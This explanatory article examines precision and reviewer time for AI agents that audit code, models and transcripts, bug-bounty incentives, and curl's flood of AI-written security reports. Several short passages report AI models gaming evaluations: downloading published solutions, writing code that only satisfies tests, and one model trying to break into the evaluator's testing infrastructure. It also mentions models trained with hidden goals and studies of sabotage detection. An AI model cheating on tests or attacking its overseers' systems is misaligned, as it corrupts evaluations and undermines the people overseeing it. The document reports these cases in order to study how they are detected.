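# Precision and reviewer time in AI agents that audit code, models and transcripts

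## What do precision and findings per reviewer hour measure?

An auditing agent is an AI system that searches something for faults and writes up what it finds. It is usually a large language model with tools that let it open files, run programs or question another AI model, and it chooses each step based on the results of the last. Each write-up contains a finding, which is a claim that one specific fault exists. People have to check the findings because some are wrong, and a wrong finding can look as convincing as a right one.

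Precision and reviewer yield are two ways to judge AI auditing agents. Precision is the share of an agent's findings that are correct. Reviewer yield is the number of real findings that people confirm per hour they spend checking. The two measures agree under some simple conditions, but auditing programmes do not always meet them, so an agent that is usually right does not always have a high reviewer yield.

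AI agents now audit code, models and transcripts. Those that audit code look mostly for security vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could use. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs these agents on open-source software and publishes a tally of the results (Anthropic, 2026). In one entry, the agent found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that any server uses to prove its identity.

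Agents that audit models look for behaviour that the developers did not intend or do not know about. Nobody has a complete list of such behaviour for a real product, so researchers test the agents on models in which they have planted it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), for example, agents investigate a model that researchers trained to have a hidden goal. The researchers know the goal, so they can check the agents' answers. Anthropic's AuditBench (2026) is a set of 56 language models with implanted behaviours that serves the same purpose.

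Agents that audit transcripts read the full record of what an AI model did during a task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run too many tests of AI models to read every transcript by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models check each transcript for signs of cheating and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reports the detections that average 5 or more. In one case that CAISI confirmed by human review, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published solution to a hacking puzzle it was working on and submitted the answer from it.

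### From candidate to fix

Anthropic's tally is detailed enough to follow a finding through every stage, starting with its entry as a candidate. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, before anyone has looked at it. Claude models produced 37,966 candidates between November 1, 2025 and November 2, 2026.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a finding is real, new and serious enough to act on. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to do this. Their staff reproduce the fault, judge whether it is a real bug and how severe it is, and write a report for the software's maintainers. They also have to weed out duplicates, which are correct findings of faults that somebody already knows about. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) gives one reason duplicates are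 hard to spot. Developers fix some security flaws silently, so if a language model reports one of those as a new discovery, there may be no public record to contradict it.

By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after this review, and Anthropic attributes the backlog of confirmed bugs to limited capacity. It had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 total reports and released fixes for 629.

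The published precision of Anthropic's agent is 94.2%, or 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates that the firms reviewed. A finding counts as correct if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely ever to fix it. The firms reviewed only about one in six candidates. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed candidates are probably not a random sample, and the share of real bugs among the other 31,590 could be quite different.

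In an earlier campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code in two weeks, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) calculate this share as 19.6% in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. It isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's later figure of 94.2%, because precision depends on what counts as correct and who decides. The Firefox share counts only reports that ended as accepted vulnerabilities, so a genuine bug that falls outside the browser's security rules lowers it, whereas the later figure can include such a bug among the correct findings.

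### What each measure needs

A false positive is a reported finding that is not a fault of the kind claimed. People measure precision by checking the tool's findings and counting the false positives. Recall is the share of the faults present that the tool reports. It is much harder to measure because nobody knows how many faults are present.

Evaluations usually get round this by using faults that are already known. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) collected 50 functions (small units of a program) in which people had recently found vulnerabilities, and gave them to five tools. They calculated recall and what they call overhead, the number of findings a person reads for each known vulnerability found. VulTrial, a tool in which several AI agents debate and filter one another's findings, reported 69 findings and found 21 of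 the 50 vulnerabilities, for a recall of 0.42 and an overhead of 3.3. Liu and Böhme's own tool, CREED, infers the programmer's assumptions and looks for ways they could fail. It reported 310 findings and found 39 of the vulnerabilities, for a recall of 0.78 and an overhead of 7.9.

Overhead is the reciprocal of precision if every finding except the expected one is assumed to be false. On that assumption, VulTrial's precision is 30% and CREED's is 13%. Liu and Böhme call the measure pessimistic, and their manual check of CREED's first finding for each function supports this. In 23 cases the finding matched the known vulnerability, and in another 14 it described a different real vulnerability. Precision for those first findings was therefore 74%, compared with 46% using the answer key alone. Any test that scores an agent against a fixed list of faults risks counting real faults as false findings,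 and the risk grows as agents get better at finding faults that the list's makers missed.

In ten of the 13 false findings, CREED had described a real weakness in the function, but code elsewhere in the program made it harmless. A reviewer has to read that other code before dismissing such a finding.

For transcripts, the answer key is a set of cases that people have labelled by hand. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises teams to sample the transcripts that an automatic scanner did not flag as well as those it did, because the unflagged ones include any faults it missed. This takes a lot of reading when faults are rare. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), estimating how much a scanner catches was the most demanding of its measurements, because it depends on the number of confirmed true cases, not the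 total number of transcripts. If one transcript in a hundred contains cheating, people reading at random will need to read about 5,000 to find 50 cases to test the scanner on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its cheating monitor on examples that its staff had already found by hand, so its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) presents the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

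The base rate is the share of examined items that contain a real fault. In AISI's case, it would be the share of all test runs that contain cheating, whether or not the monitor detected it.

Calculating reviewer yield also requires the hours spent on review, which published accounts tend to omit. Pesoli and colleagues knew how many Firefox reports there were but not how long anyone had spent on them, so they assumed half an hour to two hours per report. On that assumption, the 112 reports took 56 to 224 hours, or about 2.5 to 10 hours for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. This fourfold range is too wide to be much of a measurement. They call the exercise a sensitivity check and ask future campaigns to publish validation hours and maintainers' review hours. They would also like to see "accepted fixes per maintainer-hour", a stricter yield that counts a confirmed fault only once a fix exists.

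### The arithmetic of a reviewer's hour

Suppose that a share p of a tool's findings is real, that confirming a real finding takes t1 minutes, and that rejecting a false one takes t0 minutes. Out of 100 findings a reviewer confirms 100p, and spends 100p × t1 minutes on the real ones and 100(1 − p) × t0 minutes on the false ones. Dividing the findings by the time, and multiplying by 60 to get hours, gives the yield:

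real findings confirmed per hour = 60p / (p t1 + (1 − p) t0)

The formula holds as long as the queue is full, meaning that there is always another finding to read. It is easier to see what drives it from the other side, as the number of minutes that each real finding costs:

minutes per real finding = t1 + t0 × (1 − p)/p

The first term is the time to confirm a real finding. The second is the time to reject the false findings that arrive with it. There is one false finding per real finding at 50% precision and nine at 10%, and this ratio falls as precision rises. If the queue is full and the times to confirm or reject each finding are fixed, higher precision always means higher yield, so the two measures rank any set of tools in the same order.

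How much the yield rises depends on the starting precision. Suppose a real finding takes 60 minutes to check (t1) and a false one takes 30 (t0). Raising precision from 10% to 30% increases the yield about two and a half times, from 0.18 to 0.46 real findings an hour. Raising it from 70% to 90% increases the yield only from 0.82 to 0.95. The yield can't exceed one an hour at any precision, because each real finding takes an hour to confirm.

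Pesoli and colleagues build a similar model in dollars, but with the same validation time for true and false candidates. Keeping t1 and t0 separate matters because they can differ widely, and both vary between tools. A real finding has to go through all of triage. A reviewer may reject a false one on first reading, or a maintainer may have to work out how unfamiliar code behaves and whether an attacker controls a certain input. Even for one tool, the times may change, because reviewers' attention varies with the rate of false alarms.

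When t0 differs between tools, a less precise tool can produce more real findings per hour. A tool with 50% precision whose false findings take 30 minutes each to reject gives 0.67 real findings an hour, while a tool with 30% precision whose false findings take 5 minutes each gives 0.84. If rejecting a false finding took no time, precision would have no effect on yield. The evidence attached to a finding matters because it can help reviewers reject false findings faster. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 comparison of security testers working with and without a language model, recommends that tools link each finding to the actions and evidence behind it, so that reviewers can verify it efficiently.

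### When the queue runs dry

The other condition, a full queue, fails whenever a tool reports fewer findings than its reviewers have time to read. In an invented example, a reviewer has 40 hours and takes 60 minutes to confirm a real finding.

A reviewer has 40 hours, and takes one hour to review a real finding and 30 minutes to reject a false one. Tool A reports 20 findings, of which 90% are real. The reviewer spends 18 hours on the 18 real findings and one hour on the two false ones, then has nothing left to review for the remaining 21 hours.

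Tool B reports 200 findings, of which 30% are real. If its false findings also take 30 minutes each, the average finding takes 39 minutes, so the reviewer checks about 62 findings in the 40 hours and confirms about 18. If the false findings take only 5 minutes each, the average drops to 21.5 minutes, and the reviewer checks about 112 findings and confirms about 33.

Per hour of review, Tool A wins in both cases, with 0.95 real findings against 0.46 or 0.84. By the total at the end of the 40 hours it draws level in one case and loses badly in the other. Yield per hour and total yield are different quantities, and which tool comes out ahead on the total depends on how much time there is to spend. In the same invented example, rounded to whole findings:

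| Hours available | Tool A | Tool B, 30 minutes to reject | Tool B, 5 minutes to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 19 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| 40 | 18 | 18 | 33 |
| No limit | 18 | 60 (after 130 hours) | 60 (after about 72 hours) |

A lone volunteer with ten hours should prefer Tool A. A company that can hire reviewers until the list is finished should prefer Tool B if it values 60 fixed faults more than the extra wages. It is also possible to use both tools. A reviewer who finishes Tool A's list and spends the other 21 hours on Tool B's confirms about 28 or 36 real findings, depending on t0, if the lists do not overlap.

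A similar pattern appears among human testers. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Expert judges examined 411 candidate findings from the group that could use a language model and 139 from the group that could not. The first group had about three times as many candidates and 173% more accepted findings, so precision differed little between the groups. Accepted findings per reviewer hour would also differ little if each candidate took equally long to judge. The gain was nearly all in the total number of accepted findings, and the system's owner gets it only if reviewers check about three times as many candidates.

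A tool's precision also depends on how far down its list the reviewer reads, as Liu and Böhme's figures show. A reviewer who read everything CREED reported would read 310 findings to catch 39 known vulnerabilities. One who stopped after the first two findings for each function would read about 100 and still catch 34, or 2.9 findings per vulnerability. That is slightly better than the 3.3 for VulTrial's full list, and the reviewer would catch 13 more vulnerabilities.

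### When findings differ in value

Both measures count findings regardless of severity, so a flaw that lets an attacker forge a certificate counts the same as a crash that no attacker can trigger. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox campaign as high severity. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that reviewers had to handle 5.1 reports per vulnerability but 8 per high-severity vulnerability, so the yield is lower for a programme that is only looking for serious vulnerabilities.

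Counting findings can also favor the wrong tool. An agent that reported only real but trivial bugs would have perfect precision, and it might have a high yield per hour too, since trivial bugs are often quick to confirm. The obvious fix is to weight each finding by severity, but that requires choosing whose rating to use. Anthropic keeps separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer.

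A single finding in a transcript can matter more than a long list of others. One of AISI's test tasks was accidentally misconfigured and impossible to solve. The model taking the test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI also describes much milder cheating, such as searching the internet for solutions, which would add just as much to a count of findings.

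### Rare faults and false alarms

Precision depends as much on how rare the faults are in the material as on the tool, and people tend to misjudge how strongly rarity affects it. Stefan Axelsson worked through this problem for software that watches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Axelsson begins with a medical test that comes out positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999 false alarms. The base-rate fallacy is to focus on the test's 99% accuracy and forget how few people are ill.

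The intrusion case is more extreme. Axelsson imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations, whose logs grow by 1,000,000 records a day. It suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless records that set off an alarm. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of alarms that are real:

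p = b r / (b r + (1 − b) f)

Suppose that the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is then only 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits such a system, and that one should judge the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to catch.

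With 20 suspicious records in a million, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 means about 50 false alarms for each real one. By the formula for reviewers' time, if each false alarm took five minutes to reject (an invented figure), a reviewer would spend more than four hours on false alarms for each real alarm, before doing any work on the real one. The detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm, but so is a detector that never raises one. That detector would be right about 99.998% of the records, so overall accuracy is no guide when faults are rare.

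Several of the detectors whose test results Axelsson could compare had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imaginary site. Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that the problem remained.

It applies to AI auditors whenever they judge a large set of items, most of them innocent. In one set of 498 programming tasks, CAISI confirmed two in which OpenAI's o3 had succeeded by looking up a later version of the code, and five in which o4-mini had succeeded by writing code to satisfy the tests without properly fixing the problem, for base rates of 0.4% and 1%. Unsuccessful attempts at cheating were much more common, so the base rate is much higher for a reviewer looking for attempts than for one looking only for successes. The same tool reading the same transcripts can therefore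 have very different precision depending on what the reviewer is looking for.

This problem is hard to see in experiments, because researchers have to include enough guilty cases to have something to measure. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged pieces of work and 17 of 49 honest ones, so most flags were right. At the same rates, only 1.6% of flags would be right if 1% of the work were sabotaged. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that the share of guilty cases in a benchmark is far higher than in real use, so scores built on precision are of little use for predicting how a monitor will behave in real use. Recall and the false-alarm rate are better guides because neither depends on the base rate, although both can still change if the real cases are unlike the test cases.

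One way to handle rare faults is to make the tool stricter, so that it reports only the findings it rates most likely to be real. *VulnAgent-R2* (2026), which presents a team of AI agents for auditing code, tested this on code in which vulnerabilities are uncommon. Moving from the normal setting to a stricter one raised precision from 0.402 to 0.561 and lowered recall from 0.370 to 0.214. With the invented times used earlier, 60 minutes to confirm a finding and 30 to reject one, the stricter setting raises the yield by about a quarter, from 0.57 to 0.72 real findings an hour. It also removes about two in five of the real findings from the list, which matters only if the reviewer would have had time to finish the longer list.

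## What do bug bounties show about rewarding volume?

Software companies faced the choice between precision and volume long before AI agents could audit code, because many of them pay outsiders for findings. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of security vulnerabilities. The company decides which products are in scope and how much to pay for each kind of vulnerability, and it pays only for valid reports. Many companies run their bounties through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which collect the reports, often check them, and handle the payments.

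Most of the burden of a wrong report falls on the people who receive it. The reporter loses the time it took to write, but the vendor or platform has to pay somebody to read it, try to reproduce the fault and reject it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at Google, whose security engineers rate every report for quality, severity and impact. Google paid 632 people in 68 countries in 2023, but most of the reports it receives do not lead to any bug.

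Early figures from other programmes were just as lopsided. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* put the share of valid reports at 4.6% for Facebook and 19% on average for programmes on HackerOne. At 4.6%, about 21 invalid reports arrive for each valid one. If each took 30 minutes to reject, as in the invented examples earlier, reviewers would spend more than ten hours rejecting reports for every valid one they received.

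As with Anthropic's figures, these shares depend on what counts as valid. In HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* (2015), 14% of reports at first described bugs that the vendor later fixed. Another 33% described bugs that the vendor already knew about or would not fix, and many of those reports were technically accurate. Precision was therefore between 14% and 47%.

### Why reporters skip the checking

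Reporters could check their own findings and send only the real ones. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built a model that explains why they often don't. A reporter in the model spends t hours looking for possible vulnerabilities and v hours checking them. Write D(t) for the number of candidates found, Φ for the share of them that are real, b for the bounty, and W for what an hour of the reporter's time is worth elsewhere. The reporter's gain is

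b Φ D(t) − W (t + v)

Checking takes time but earns the reporter nothing extra, because a reporter who submits every candidate collects the bounty on all the real ones. The reporter's best choice is therefore not to check at all (v = 0), and the precision of the reports is Φ, the same as that of the raw candidates.

Now suppose that the reporter does check I(v) of the candidates and throws away the false ones. The number of false reports that reach the vendor falls to

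(1 − Φ)(D(t) − I(v))

and the vendor saves the cost of processing the rest. The reporter does the work and the vendor gets the whole benefit. Competition makes the problem worse, because vendors usually pay only the first person to report a bug. A reporter who stops to check may lose the bounty to somebody who didn't.

Reporters still have to spend time producing a report, and language models reduce that time. In a hypothetical program that pays $1,000 per valid report, a reporter who values an hour at $50 and needs two hours to write a report should send it only if it has at least a 10% chance of being valid. If an AI tool writes it for $2, a 1 in 500 chance is enough. At that break-even point, the reporter makes no profit on average, and the vendor's reviewers, at 30 minutes per rejection, spend about 250 hours on false reports for each valid one.

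Laszka and colleagues compared three ways for a vendor to respond. An accuracy threshold admits only people whose reports are valid often enough. A rate limit caps how many reports each person can send in a given period. Their own proposal, which they call a validation reward, deducts a charge from the reporter's earnings for each invalid report. They gave the model illustrative numbers, with four candidates in five false, and calculated how much each policy could improve the vendor's result compared with having no policy:

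| Policy | All reporters good at checking | Some reporters slow at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Charge for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The best accuracy threshold in the first column was 74%. By the model's formula, a reporter has to check about 91% of their candidates to meet it. That takes a lot of time for people who check slowly, so they search less or leave. A charge works better when reporters check at different speeds, because each person can decide how much checking is worthwhile. The rate limit was the easiest policy to get wrong. A loose limit had little effect, and one that was too tight could leave the vendor worse off than no policy. If the bounty was too low, any of the three policies could drive reporters away.

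The percentages come from chosen inputs, so they are not forecasts for a real programme. The model also assumes that reporters care only about money and time, that checking never gives a wrong answer, and that no two people report the same bug. The last assumption is less realistic now that many reporters run similar AI tools on the same code. But the argument about who bears the burden of checking requires only that a programme rewards valid reports and does not penalise invalid ones.

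### More reporters or better findings

Discouraging reporters has a drawback, because bounties work by attracting many of them. *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) uses public records from HackerOne and from Wooyun, a Chinese platform. On HackerOne, higher rewards were associated with more reported vulnerabilities. Wooyun let people report a vulnerability in almost any organisation's website, even if the organisation had not asked. According to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, this reached about 70 times as many organisations as HackerOne's 99 public programmes. A report became public if the organisation did not deal with it within 45 days, but many organisations, especially those with smaller websites, were not prepared to deal with the reports.

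The number of reports fell over time in many HackerOne programmes, which the Penn State team took as a sign of improving security. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, a study of 35 public HackerOne programmes, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found another likely cause in reporters leaving for newer programmes. For a person who stays with one programme, the chance of finding another bug falls faster than the accumulated rewards rise. They estimate that this person's expected payoff drops by about 27% each time the number of bugs already found doubles. For a person who spreads their work across all programmes, it rises slightly.

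For vendors, the number of reporters matters more than how long each one stays. A programme with twice as many reporters had slightly more than twice as many rewarded bugs. Maillart and colleagues explain this by the variety of skills in a crowd, since each person finds the bugs that suit their way of working and then runs out. They advise vendors to focus on recruiting new people. However, a well-known company may attract both more reporters and more bugs, so the figures don't prove that recruitment causes discoveries. Laszka and colleagues also object that enrolling as many people as possible brings a large increase in invalid reports, which the study leaves out because it counts only rewarded bugs.

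A vendor can also try to attract better findings by changing what it pays for. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for vulnerabilities in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the rewards for its least sensitive products unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the six months after the change with the 18 months before it. Confirmed vulnerabilities in the most sensitive products rose by three a month, and reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards showed no significant rise.

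The total number of confirmed vulnerabilities also rose, by about 13 a month, or 37%, but the statistical tests did not establish that the higher rewards caused this. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more than newcomers usually do, and existing reporters turned to the more valuable targets.

Higher payments had less effect in some categories than in others. Google's average payment for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity more than tripled, and it received 55% more of them. Sridhar and Ng had earlier estimated, from more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, that the number of reports typically changes little with the size of the bounty (cited in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). Both sets of data predate the flood of AI-written reports. Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed vulnerabilities, so their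 figures do not show how many invalid reports Google's engineers had to read to find the additional vulnerabilities.

### What the platforms' rules did

HackerOne's first broad measure against invalid reports was a reputation score. Each reporter starts with 100 points, gains 7 when the vendor fixes the reported bug and loses 5 when the vendor closes a report as not applicable. Bounties add more points. A reporter gains 2 points for a duplicate sent before the vendor closes the original report, but loses 5 for one sent after the fix was public. The score affects how many reports a person may send.

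After HackerOne introduced the scores, the share of reports that led to a fix rose from 14% to 20%. When it capped submissions from people with low scores three months later, the share rose to 23%. Clearly invalid reports fell from 53% of the total to 39% and then 36%. HackerOne was growing quickly at the time and had no comparison group, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

The top 10% of reporters by reputation found 80% of the valid vulnerabilities, while the bottom half sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. In programmes that invite only people with high scores, 15% of reports were invalid, compared with 47% in public programmes. But a vendor that admits only the top 10% would lose the 20% of valid vulnerabilities that everyone else found, unless the people it admits find the same bugs.

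HackerOne later let vendors set their own minimum score. *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* (2016) recommends a strict minimum for teams that can handle only a few reports at a time and a loose one for teams that want as many people as possible looking. Newcomers and others below the minimum get a few trial reports so that they can still report something important. HackerOne chose volume for its own bounty. In a review of its 2015 results, it said it tolerated a lower share of valid reports because an open programme with good pay attracts the most people.

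A higher share of valid reports doesn't always mean more valid reports. HackerOne (2018) describes how the mapping company Mapbox used a strict minimum score along with other measures. Mapbox received 97 fewer reports in its second year, and the valid share rose from 11% to 15%. If it had received 500 reports in the first year, valid reports would have risen from 55 to about 60. If it had received 300, they would have fallen from 33 to about 30. Reviewers would have saved time in both cases, but in the second the company would have learned of fewer vulnerabilities.

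Platforms and vendors have since added stricter rules, which Oyama and colleagues list:

| Platform or programme | When | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | July 2023 | No payment below a minimum number and share of valid reports |
| Code4rena | By 2025 | Tighter submission limits for people with weak records |
| Immunefi | October 2025 | One report a day for newcomers until their first paid report |
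| Node.js | February 2026 | No reports from newcomers without a track record |
| Bugcrowd | March 2026 | Permanent bans for mass-submitting low-effort reports |
| GitHub | May 2026 | A working demonstration of every reported bug |
| Cantina | By 2026 | A deposit with each report, which Cantina keeps if the report is spam or low-effort AI output |

Cantina's deposit resembles the charge that did well in the 2016 model. In the invented example with a $1,000 bounty and a $2 report, a $20 deposit lost on every invalid report raises the chance of being valid that a report needs to break even from one in 500 to about one in 46. Cantina returns the deposit when it rejects a report made in good faith. This protects honest reporters but requires a reviewer to judge whether a report was careless or merely wrong.

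GitHub requires reporters to supply a reproducer, an input or script that triggers the fault again. This makes them do the checking that the 2016 model predicts they will skip, and it gives reviewers something they can run. The requirement can also exclude real findings. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys to several programmes, and reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof of exploitation. To provide it, GitGuardian would have had to use the keys to attack someone's system.

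Platforms also screen reports before they reach the vendor. In HackerOne's *Double your signal, double your fun*, the security lead at WordPress credited the company's screening service with reducing noise by more than 30%. HackerOne now uses AI agents for part of this work. Lee (2026), who runs operations at HackerOne, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the agents handle close to half of all submissions by closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action. Lee puts their accuracy on these simpler decisions at or above that of HackerOne's human analysts. A reporter who comments on an automatic closure gets a human review. HackerOne also requires people to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme. Lee says the ratio of good reports to noise is improving, but gives no figure for it and does not say how many newcomers left.

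### What it costs to keep people out

Oyama and colleagues studied when such rules help the vendor. In their model, attackers and expert reporters race to find the same severe vulnerabilities. A rule against spam burdens reporters, in time or money, but not attackers, who never use the platform. Reporters join until the expected gain from taking part no longer exceeds that burden. The vendor pays for bounties, for handling reports, and for any vulnerability that an attacker reaches first.

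In the main example, a stricter rule reduces the number of expert reporters from about 26 to 9. The vendor saves money because it receives about 60% fewer reports, but it also loses money because attackers reach about 41% more of the severe vulnerabilities first. The rule saves money overall only if reports are expensive enough to handle. The break-even cost per report rises with the damage from a breach, so the rule is most likely to hurt vendors that would lose the most in an attack.

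Bug hunters who stay face less competition and search harder, so each one's chance of being first to find a given severe bug rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. The harm can be hard for the platform to see, because average earnings and success rates improve while the vendor's software becomes less safe. Reviewer yield can mislead in the same way when reviewers run out of reports to check.

The model leaves out the low-quality reports that the rules are meant to stop. Its reports come from experts doing real searches, so it captures what a vendor loses when good reporters leave but not what the vendor gains when spammers leave. The main example also uses invented values, and its result can reverse if attackers have less to gain. In that example, a vendor that can freely adjust its bounty never benefits from the rule, because it could reduce the number of participants by paying less.

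Even so, Oyama and colleagues derive a test that a vendor can apply to its own records. A rule has helped if the money it saves on handling reports and paying bounties exceeds the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the cost of a breach. Suppose a vendor receives two fewer such reports a year and a breach would cost it $200,000. The rule has helped if it saves more than $400,000 a year. It may still have helped if it saves less, because the test assumes that attackers find and exploit every vulnerability that goes unreported.

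Apple's limits on bug reports may already have delayed one serious finding. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Apple capped the number of reports each person can have open and imposed waiting periods, after its engineers received many convincing AI-written reports about invented or purely theoretical flaws. Bynario, an Italian security startup, used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential vulnerabilities in macOS in three weeks. Apple's system blocked its report of one that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. A cap encourages reporters to send their strongest findings first, but they can do that only if they know which findings are strongest and are still under the cap.

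Accepting reports from anyone can also drive away good reporters. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes the frustration of Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, at how long programmes now take to review legitimate reports. After contributing to certain programmes for a decade, Shah no longer expects to send them original research.

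### False reports, duplicates and real findings in 2026

Lee dates the start of the AI-driven surge on HackerOne to February 2026. Submissions in the third quarter were 130% higher than a year earlier. Bugcrowd reported that its queue grew 334% in three weeks. These figures do not distinguish programmes that receive too many false reports from those that receive more real ones than they can handle, and the two problems need different remedies.

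GitHub's problem was mainly false or worthless reports. Its security team complained of submissions without a demonstration, attacks that failed under scrutiny, and types of findings that GitHub had already said it would not accept. Elastic, which makes search software, used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year and saw a sharp rise in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Elastic says its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they will close without action. Reviewers in both programmes therefore spend most of their time rejecting reports. Requiring reproducers, deposits or a minimum level of accuracy can help.

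The Linux kernel's security list had a different problem, duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Lee gives the same explanation for high duplicate rates in open-source programmes on HackerOne. If duplicates are accepted, as in Anthropic's count, precision could be near 100% even when reviewers learn almost nothing new.

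Duplicates also weaken the case for ever larger crowds. Maillart and colleagues attributed the success of large programmes to the variety of people in them, and a hundred people running the same scanner on the same code add little variety. However, in the economic model of *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, policies that reduce duplicate reports can leave the firm worse off.

Some vendors have more real, new findings than they can fix. HackerOne's *Security Research Report* (2026) found that security teams were resolving critical vulnerabilities 61% faster than two years before, while the backlog of valid, unresolved findings had grown by 131%. Penalizing invalid reports would not reduce that backlog. Vendors could shift their rewards towards the most serious vulnerabilities, as Google did in 2024, or ask reporters to help fix the bugs they find. Torvalds wants people who find a bug with AI to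 write a patch for it too.

In March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that HackerOne said AI had increased submissions beyond what triage could handle. False reports, duplicates and reports of new vulnerabilities can all add to that load, so the pause does not show that most of the submissions were wrong.

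HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that programmes can respond to these floods without ending their bounties, but that open-source projects may find the other options harder to use because of their open principles and limited resources. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

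## What happened at curl as reports went from mostly wrong to mostly right?

Phones, cars, televisions and many online services contain curl. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that there are about 30 billion copies. In 2025 a team of seven checked the security reports curl received, and only Stenberg worked on curl full time.

Most of the reports that curl's reviewers read in 2025 were wrong, and AI had fabricated some of them. From March 2026, far more reports arrived and most were accurate. Stenberg wrote about both periods as they happened, on a blog and in emails headed *Daniel's week*. His posts and emails show how the changes in precision and volume affected largely the same group of reviewers.

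### The share of reports that were vulnerabilities

curl began paying for reports in April 2019, with rewards that ran from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. Six years later Stenberg, who posts on social media as bagder, added up the results. Of 520 reports, 78 had identified a vulnerability (15%) and 104 had identified a bug that was not a security problem (20%). The other 338 were not applicable for one reason or another. The team had marked 11 of them as "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model.

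The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities was already falling. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that, by early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. Many of the rest were just as poor, but the team could only suspect that an AI had written them. In a February 2026 talk, Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to be a real vulnerability, and that the figure was now one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

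The confirmed share of reports recovered abruptly in March 2026, by Stenberg's account. By April 22 it was 15 to 16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, but most were very good. In October, Stenberg explained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that he no longer called them "slop" because they were typically correct, though much too long.

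| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI-written reports | | About one in six |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | 3 to 4 a week in September | 3 to 5% |
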